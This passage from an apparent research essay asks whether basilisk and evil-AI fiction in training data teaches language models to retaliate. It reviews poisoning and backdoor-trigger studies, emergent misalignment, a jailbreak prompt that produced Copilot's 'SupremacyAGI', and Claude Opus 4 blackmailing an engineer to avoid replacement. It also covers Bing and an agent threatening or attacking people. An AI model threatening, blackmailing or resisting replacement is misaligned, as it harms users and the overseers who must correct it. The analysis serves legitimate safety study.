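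None of the test scenarios had appeared in the stories. The model had learned a general rule about harming people who insult it, and it applied the rule as an assistant even though every character in the stories was human. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, showed the same pattern, but its results are harder to interpret because even the untrained version sometimes gave bad advice to rude users. It apparently treated the insult as a rejection of its earlier, safer advice and dropped that advice.

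This makes it more plausible that text could teach a model to retaliate, and it makes the basilisk less important, since ordinary stories of human revenge could have the same effect. But the stories in the experiment were much more likely to influence the model than a web page would be, because the researchers trained a finished assistant and presented each story as the assistant's own reply to a user who had asked for one.

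They also found that a model picks up more habits from some characters than from others. In one set of stories, helpful characters start talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters start talking about crows. After training on both, the assistant was more likely to bring up bees than crows. When the researchers instructed a model to be unhelpful and dismissive, it picked up more from the dismissive characters.

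If this holds for AI characters, Roko's well-meaning machine should influence an assistant more than Ellison's AM, which hates everyone. But the helpful characters in these stories spend their time politely giving advice, as an assistant does, whereas few retellings of the basilisk show it helping anyone.

### Text marked as false

Most people who write about the basilisk reject it or treat it as a joke. Several experiments give reason to doubt that a model would learn the rejection along with the story.

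In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents containing invented claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. He put emphatic notices before and after each document saying that nothing in it was true. When he later asked about the claims, the model identified them as fictional about 9% of the time. For the Sheeran documents, the figure was 22% with or without the notices.

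Penman points out that models interpret such notices correctly when the notice and the document are both in the context window. The problem arises in training, perhaps because the notice is so short compared with the document. Nearly all the tokens the model learns to predict belong to a story in which Sheeran won.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports a similar result. One of its warnings stated that somebody had inserted the document into the training data to make the model believe something false. Such warnings reduced belief only in the most outrageous claims. The researchers also found that the apparent credibility of a document's source made no difference.

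A page may therefore affect a model even if its author dismisses the basilisk. IFLScience's article puts its objections near the end, so it is a little like one of Penman's documents with a notice at the bottom. Most of the sentences a model learns to predict from it are about an AI that tortures people.

The basilisk differs from Penman's test in two important ways, though. Penman tested whether a model believed a claim, whereas the worry about the basilisk is that a model will act like the AI in the story. Many writers on the basilisk also do more than attach a warning. They call it a thought experiment throughout, and some spend pages on why no sensible AI would carry out the threat, which a model may learn as easily as the rest.

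Models can learn a restriction when their training documents describe it. According to Edward James Young's summary of *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the researchers trained Nemotron 120B on documents about AIs that misbehave only in a mode that a special token switches on. The trained model misbehaved in that mode and behaved well otherwise. By analogy, a page explaining that assistants don't threaten people might do more good than one that describes a threat and then calls it silly.

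A better test would present the same punishing AI in a novel, a forecast and a rebuttal, train a separate model on each, and compare how the models treat people. None of these experiments does this, so nobody knows how much the tone of basilisk pages matters.

### Comparing the amounts

The experiments used far more text than the web is likely to contain about the basilisk. Suppose there are 20,000 basilisk pages, twice as many as in the earlier example, with 1,000 tokens each. That would be 20 million tokens, or 1/250 of the 5 billion tokens of bad-AI documents that Tice and colleagues spread through the main stage of training.

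Those 5 billion tokens raised the rate of bad choices on matched scenarios by six percentage points. If the effect were proportional to the amount of text, 20 million tokens would raise it by 0.024 points, or about one extra bad choice in 4,000. The pages would also be more diluted in a commercial corpus of 5 trillion tokens, where they would make up four tokens in every million, compared with 10,000 in every million for the bad-AI documents.

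This comparison probably understates the effect in situations that closely resemble the basilisk. Tice and colleagues' documents covered 2,671 scenarios, while the basilisk pages all describe roughly one. If the 5 billion tokens were divided equally, each scenario would get about 1.9 million, or just under four in every million tokens of their training data.

| Text | Tokens | Where it appears in training |
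|---|---|---|
| All bad-AI documents in Tice and colleagues' main experiment | 5 billion | 1% of the main stage |
| Bad-AI documents for one scenario, on average | 1.9 million | About 4 tokens per million in the main stage |
| Bad-AI documents added late | 500 million | About 1% of midtraining, or half of a short extra stage |
| Kutasov and colleagues' first set of stories | 14 million | A separate stage after pretraining |
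| Basilisk pages (assumed) | 20 million | 4 tokens per million in a 5-trillion-token corpus |

By this measure, the basilisk makes up about the same share of a commercial corpus as each scenario did in the experiment, with about ten times as many tokens. A model might therefore become a few percentage points more likely to behave badly in a scenario very like Roko's, at least before post-training. This estimate is probably too high, because the experiment also included documents about thousands of other scenarios in which AIs behaved badly, and these may have reinforced one another. Every document in the experiment also showed an AI making the bad choice, whereas much of the writing about the basilisk is about Yudkowsky's temper or the weaknesses of the argument.

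The other difficulty is that training on bad-AI documents from the beginning made no difference on the unmatched scenarios. Basilisk pages would therefore be unlikely to change how a model treats a user who has merely been unhelpful. The situation those pages describe, in which an AI decides whether to torture someone who failed to fund its creation, rarely arises for an assistant.

The total number of tokens is also a poor guide to a text's effect when models see the text at different stages of training. Kutasov and colleagues got a clear improvement from 14 million tokens of stories, less than the assumed amount of basilisk text, but they trained the model on the stories in a separate stage after pretraining, without other text mixed in. In *Story Imprinting*, the 100 stories with insults made up 1.7% of the fine-tuning data, more than 4,000 times the assumed share of basilisk text in a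 commercial corpus.

### What 250 poisoned documents can do

A well-known result seems to contradict this arithmetic. In a 2025 study that Tice and colleagues cite, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a hidden trigger in a language model, and that the number needed stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. 20,000 basilisk pages might therefore seem more than enough.

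A poisoned document of this kind pairs a rare string of characters with whatever response the attacker wants, such as gibberish. Almost nothing else in the training data contains the string, so the model learns what follows it almost entirely from the attacker's documents. Adding another trillion tokens of ordinary text hardly matters, because that text doesn't show the string followed by anything else.

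The worry is that a model will threaten people in conversations where nobody has mentioned the basilisk. Those conversations contain an ordinary event, such as a user refusing to help, rather than a rare string. The training data contains an immense number of passages in which people and AIs respond to such events without threatening anyone. Basilisk pages would have to outweigh those passages, so their share of the relevant text matters as well as their number. They also vary too much to teach the model one consistent response.

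The result does apply to the name "Roko's basilisk", a rare phrase that seldom appears outside discussions of the story. A few hundred pages might be enough for a model to learn what usually follows it, however large the rest of the corpus is. This could help explain how a model can describe the basilisk in detail, or play the part when a user asks for it by name. An attacker could go further and publish pages in which an AI's threat to the reader always follows some unusual phrase.

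The insult in *Story Imprinting* is an intermediate case because it works as a trigger, but any user might produce it by accident. Fine-tuning on 100 stories was enough to teach the response, but nobody has shown that a similar number scattered through pretraining would do the same. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of documents could change a model's general behaviour, or whether the number would have to grow with the training data.

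## Chatbots that have threatened people

The clearest sign of the basilisk's influence on a language model would be an unprompted threat against someone for failing to help an AI. The best-known threats don't fit this description well. Two cases partly fit it. In 2024 a Microsoft chatbot demanded worship, and in 2026 an AI agent attacked a programmer.

| Case | What the person had done | What the AI did | Closest pattern |
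|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, 2023 | Published its secret rules | Warned that it might put its own survival first | Self-defence |
| Copilot as "SupremacyAGI", 2024 | Declined to worship it | Threatened torture and prison | Film villain, and partly the basilisk |
| Claude Opus 4 in a test, 2025 | Planned to replace it | Threatened to reveal an affair | Self-defence |
| An OpenClaw agent, 2026 | Rejected its code | Published a personal attack | Angry person, and partly the basilisk |

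### Bing and the student who exposed its rules

In early February 2023 Microsoft gave a small group of people access to a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, soon got it to reveal its codename, Sydney, and what looked like a list of confidential rules. He posted a screenshot on Twitter. Five days later he asked the chatbot what it knew about him.

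TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* reports that Bing correctly listed a user's public details and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". Bing said it didn't want to harm him, but added, "I also do not want to be harmed by you", and ended with a smiley face. In *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*, Tangermann quotes Bing as saying that if it had to choose between the user's survival and its own, it would "probably choose my own".

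The model can't have learned about the leak in training, because the leak was only five days old. Bing could search the web, so it presumably found von Hagen's posts before replying. The text it was continuing would then have included evidence that this user had exposed rules it was supposed to keep secret.

Bing also told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", then deleted its messages. Lazar posted a screen recording, which is harder to fake than a screenshot. Futurism reported that when the journalist Avram Piltch asked Bing about its haters, the chatbot said it could sue them, or harm them "in retaliation, but only if they harm me first or request harmful content". The programmer Simon Willison used a very similar line as the title of his roundup that week (Willison, 2023, *Bing*).

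These threats are conditional, as Roko's was, but they respond to things people do to the chatbot, whereas Roko's AI punishes people for doing too little to help create it. HAL is a closer match for Bing, since it also guards a secret, but a person whose secrets somebody had just published might write much the same reply as Bing did.

After the first week, Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that it sometimes reflected the tone of the person writing to it. The company thought most users would never see this, because it took a lot of prompting. That explanation may fit some of the stranger exchanges, but von Hagen's question, at least as TIME reports it, was fairly neutral.

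### SupremacyAGI

In February 2024, people began sharing a message that made Microsoft's Copilot, the successor to the Bing chatbot, act like a tyrant. According to Windows Central's *Meet Microsoft Copilot's "evil twin," SupremacyAGI*, the user complained about the chatbot's new name, SupremacyAGI, and a legal duty to worship it, both made up, and asked to carry on as equals and friends.

Garrison Lovely, an X user, tried the message, and Copilot replied, "I am your superior and your master". He said he wasn't comfortable with worship and asked what would happen if he refused. Copilot described an army of drones, robots and cyborgs, and added, "I can torture you with unimaginable pain or erase your memories and personality." It also cited a "Supremacy Act of 2024", listed prison and a mind-controlling implant among the penalties, and ordered him to declare his worship "or else".

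Of these cases, this one sounds the most like the basilisk, because an AI that claims to be far above humans threatens to torture someone for refusing to worship it. But the user's message had already included the name, the duty to worship and the refusal. The model added only the punishment, and in most stories about an AI that people must worship by law, the AI would react badly to a refusal.

SupremacyAGI also demanded obedience to an AI that already existed, and didn't blame anyone for delaying its creation. When a user asked how things had gone wrong, Copilot told a story much closer to *The Terminator* than to anything Roko wrote, in which the AI became self-aware, decided it was superior to humans and enslaved them with its robots.

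Lovely needed several attempts to get his reply. People chose which conversations to post, so the screenshots don't show how often the message succeeded. But several people got similar results independently, and Microsoft didn't dispute that the replies were real. Microsoft first called them "an exploit, not a feature", in a response quoted by Daily Dot. It later blamed a small number of prompts that people had "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems", according to *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024).

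That explanation is fair for a message about an invented law requiring worship, but it is less convincing for an exchange that Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, had with Copilot at about the same time. He asked whether he should end his life. Copilot first told him that he had a lot to live for, then suggested that perhaps he didn't, and finished with a devil emoji. Fraser denied using any trick. His prompt, as Davalos and Bass describe it, did not mention an AI ruler, and Copilot demanded nothing in its reply, so a story about an AI that punishes disobedience does little to explain the exchange.

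Another user told Copilot that she had post-traumatic stress disorder and that emojis would cause her extreme pain. Copilot used one, apologised, and then used three more before writing that it didn't care whether she lived or died. Its own earlier mistakes may have made this reply more likely. After the first few emojis, the conversation contained a character who kept hurting a vulnerable person after promising not to, and open cruelty was a plausible way for that character to continue.

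### Blackmail in a company that didn't exist

The most famous threat came from a test of the AI model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic, which developed the model, placed it in a fictional company and gave it access to email (Fortune, 2025). The model could learn from the emails that the company was about to replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers also prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. In most runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

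Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model could realistically only accept replacement or try blackmail. It reported that the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself when they were available. According to Willison (2026), a member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results that were "visceral enough to land with people". The test therefore shows what a model may do when it has no ethical way to preserve itself, but provides little evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter such behaviour.

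Anthropic documented the test itself, so the evidence that it happened is much better than for the conversations in the chatbot screenshots. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, recall that the earlier research found models from across the industry blackmailing people in such scenarios. In later experiments at Anthropic, the blackmail rate was 65% before the researchers added documents about good conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike that training.

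Claude's threat was ordinary blackmail. Claude sent it while the engineer could still change his mind, and stood to gain if he did. Stormy is in the same position in Schwarz's example, with a real secret and a victim who can read her message. People also describe the basilisk as blackmail, but Roko's AI has to influence people before it exists and then punish them when it is too late to change what they did.

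Anthropic's researchers considered three explanations for the blackmail. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded it, lessons from other tasks might have carried over badly, or safety training might not have covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They settled mainly on the third, partly because misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning in their experiments, even in the model that had received no extra documents. If the rewards had been causing the misbehaviour, it should have increased. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as saying that post-training at the time "wasn't making it worse" but wasn't making it better either.

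This is good evidence that the tendency came from pretraining, but pretraining covers nearly everything people write, including many stories about people that involve adultery, compromising secrets and threatened jobs. Kutasov and colleagues said only that science fiction was the most likely source, but The Next Web (2026) wrote that "Claude did what the stories said it would do". Neither traced the blackmail to a particular document.

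### An agent whose code was refused

Lynch and colleagues also mention an incident that happened outside of testing. An AI agent known as MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model broad permission to act by itself. The agent submitted code to matplotlib, a free library for drawing graphs, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision.

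This case resembles the basilisk only in that an AI tried to harm a person for refusing its request. The maintainer had rejected one piece of code, rather than refusing to help create an AI, and the agent was trying to change a decision he could still reverse. Programmers also sometimes complain publicly about maintainers who reject their work, so the agent could have learned this behaviour from people.

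The agent's instructions may have mattered as much as its training. Lewis explains that each time an OpenClaw agent starts, it loads SOUL.md, a file that describes its character. The agent may be able to edit this file itself, and an attacker can sometimes trick it into doing so. A few combative lines in that file could have had the same effect as the message about SupremacyAGI.

Lewis also describes an agent called Tom that responded more mildly to a similar setback. After Wikipedia's editors blocked it, Tom published a post defending its edits and criticising the site's rules about bots. In the passage she quotes, Tom complains that it can't reply but doesn't threaten anyone.

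Agents also write for one another. Lewis studied the first twelve days of Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. Her public dataset includes 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments. She found agents putting human culture to practical use. For example, they borrowed the chains of attribution that Islamic scholars use to authenticate sayings of the Prophet, and adapted them to check whether a piece of software or a memory could be trusted.

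An agent could presumably borrow from the basilisk in the same way. A researcher could search the dataset for the name but would then have to read the posts, because an agent that explains or jokes about the basilisk isn't threatening anyone. People can also dictate what their agents post, so for her case studies Lewis chose agents whose records ruled this out.

### The villains that misaligned models admire

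Another way to look for the basilisk's influence is to ask a badly behaved model which AIs it admires. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI produced such models by accident. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for computer code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw that nothing in the data pointed out.

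The resulting models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising the Nazis and suggesting that AIs should enslave humans. When the researchers asked one for its wish, it answered, "I wish I could kill humans who are dangerous to me." The answers were clearly misaligned 20% of the time on a selected group of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger one. GPT-4o without this training almost never gave such answers. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

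The Truthful AI team also got malicious answers from models trained on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and those models gave malicious answers about 40% of the time.

The Financial Times' *How AI models can optimise for malice* reports that one misaligned model, when asked to name an inspiring AI from science fiction, chose AM, the torturer in Ellison's story. Neither the Financial Times nor Quanta Magazine reports a model naming Skynet or the basilisk. The basilisk's absence means little because the question asked for a fictional character, and most people know the basilisk as a thought experiment.

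The choice of AM also doesn't show that Ellison's story made the model malicious. The fine-tuning data was faulty code, with no stories in it. It seems more likely that the model had taken on a generally wicked character and so picked a wicked AI when asked about AIs. The same training led models to recommend Nazis as dinner guests. OpenAI's researchers studied the effect and similarly concluded that the faulty data strengthens a persona, learned in pretraining, that is marked by immoral or toxic speech. That persona could come from text about people as easily as from text about AIs.

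It would be more useful to ask models what should happen to people who refused to help build AI. If misaligned models often proposed punishing such people, and models trained without basilisk pages didn't, that would be evidence that the story influenced the misaligned models.

### Conversations about what an AI is

The basilisk should be more likely to appear in conversations about an AI's own nature. Shanahan and Singler studied two such conversations, in which Shanahan steered Claude 3 Opus towards consciousness, religion and the end of the world. He opened the first by pretending to whisper and asking for a story about the model's situation. Claude wrote about an AI assistant called Charlie, whose organisation is always watching it. In the second, he had Claude act as a computer with godlike powers.

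In that second conversation, Shanahan asked Claude to become a goddess who was both mother and seducer. Claude then announced in capitals that it would devour his ego and annihilate his identity, which would look like a threat in a screenshot. Shanahan and Singler noticed that in the first conversation, Claude stopped whispering whenever he did. This supports Microsoft's claim that a chatbot can pick up a user's tone.

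Shanahan and Singler mention the basilisk as part of the online culture around such conversations. Shanahan took his whispering prompt from LessWrong, and Roko himself appears in the paper, accusing the writer janus of seeking attention with similar experiments. But Claude doesn't mention the basilisk in any of the replies they quote. When Shanahan raised hyperstition, which would have been a natural cue for it, Claude mentioned the rebellious robots of *R.U.R.* and the godlike machines of the novelist Vernor Vinge. It then imagined its future self as a shaman, or as an enlightened being who guides humanity. Shanahan and Singler take such replies as evidence that models trained on this culture tend to play benevolent AIs.

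### Resemblance and source

A model's resemblance to a story in its answer is evidence that it learned from that story only if the answer would have been less likely without it. Suppose that basilisk pages raise the chance of a threat in reply to the SupremacyAGI message from 88% to 90%. Seeing a threat then multiplies the odds that those pages had an influence by only 90/88, or about 1.02. Now suppose that a model, in a conversation about something else, threatens somebody for not having funded AI research. If basilisk pages raise the chance of that from one in ten million to one in a million, seeing it multiplies the odds by ten. These figures are invented, but they show why threats that a user has set up are such weak evidence that the model learned from those pages.

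The essay *Are misaligned LLMs acting out sci-fi stories* attributes misaligned behavior to fiction about rebellious AIs, and notes that even likeable machines such as R2-D2 often go against their programming. Transformer adds that a prompt may only have to resemble a story about a scheming AI for the model to take on that role. The blackmail test fits this idea fairly well, since Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the AI had another name. But the new name may simply have weakened the effect of Claude's safety training, and the resulting behavior could have come from stories about desperate employees rather than AIs.

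Imitation of angry people explains Bing's replies and the attack on the matplotlib maintainer at least as well. The attack may also have come from a learned drive to finish tasks, because an agent that developers have rewarded for getting code accepted may treat a refusal as an obstacle. Several of these causes could also operate together. A user's message can prompt a model to play a role, and the model can then draw the drones from fiction about AI and the insults from human quarrels.

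Tracing an answer to training text could separate some of these explanations. The simplest method is to search for the answer's exact words, which Shanahan and Singler recommend doing on the web. They say that if a phrase doesn't turn up, the model is probably doing more than repeating what it has read. But a failed search doesn't rule out a source. When Claude chanted a garbled version of a passage from the occultist Aleister Crowley's "Gnostic Mass", Shanahan and Singler still recognised it.

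A match between a chatbot's words and an earlier text can also be misleading. Claude's talk of a "mindfire" seems to lead back to a 1998 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, but Shanahan had used the word in his opening prompt. Anyone tracing a threat to its sources first has to set aside what the user supplied. For SupremacyAGI, that would leave mainly the punishments and the robot army, since the user supplied the name and the duty to worship.

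A second method estimates how much the probability of an answer would have changed if a particular document had counted slightly more in training. Researchers can then rank documents by influence, which can reveal sources that share no wording with the answer. But a ranking may include several kinds of story, as it did with the HAL script and the man dying of thirst. The method also measures only the effect of small changes to individual documents, and thousands of basilisk pages might matter together even if none ranks highly.

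The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the pages. Outsiders can't do any of this properly for Bing, Copilot or Claude, because the companies keep their training data private. Anthropic could run the second method on Claude's blackmail messages to see whether stories about AIs ranked above stories about people.
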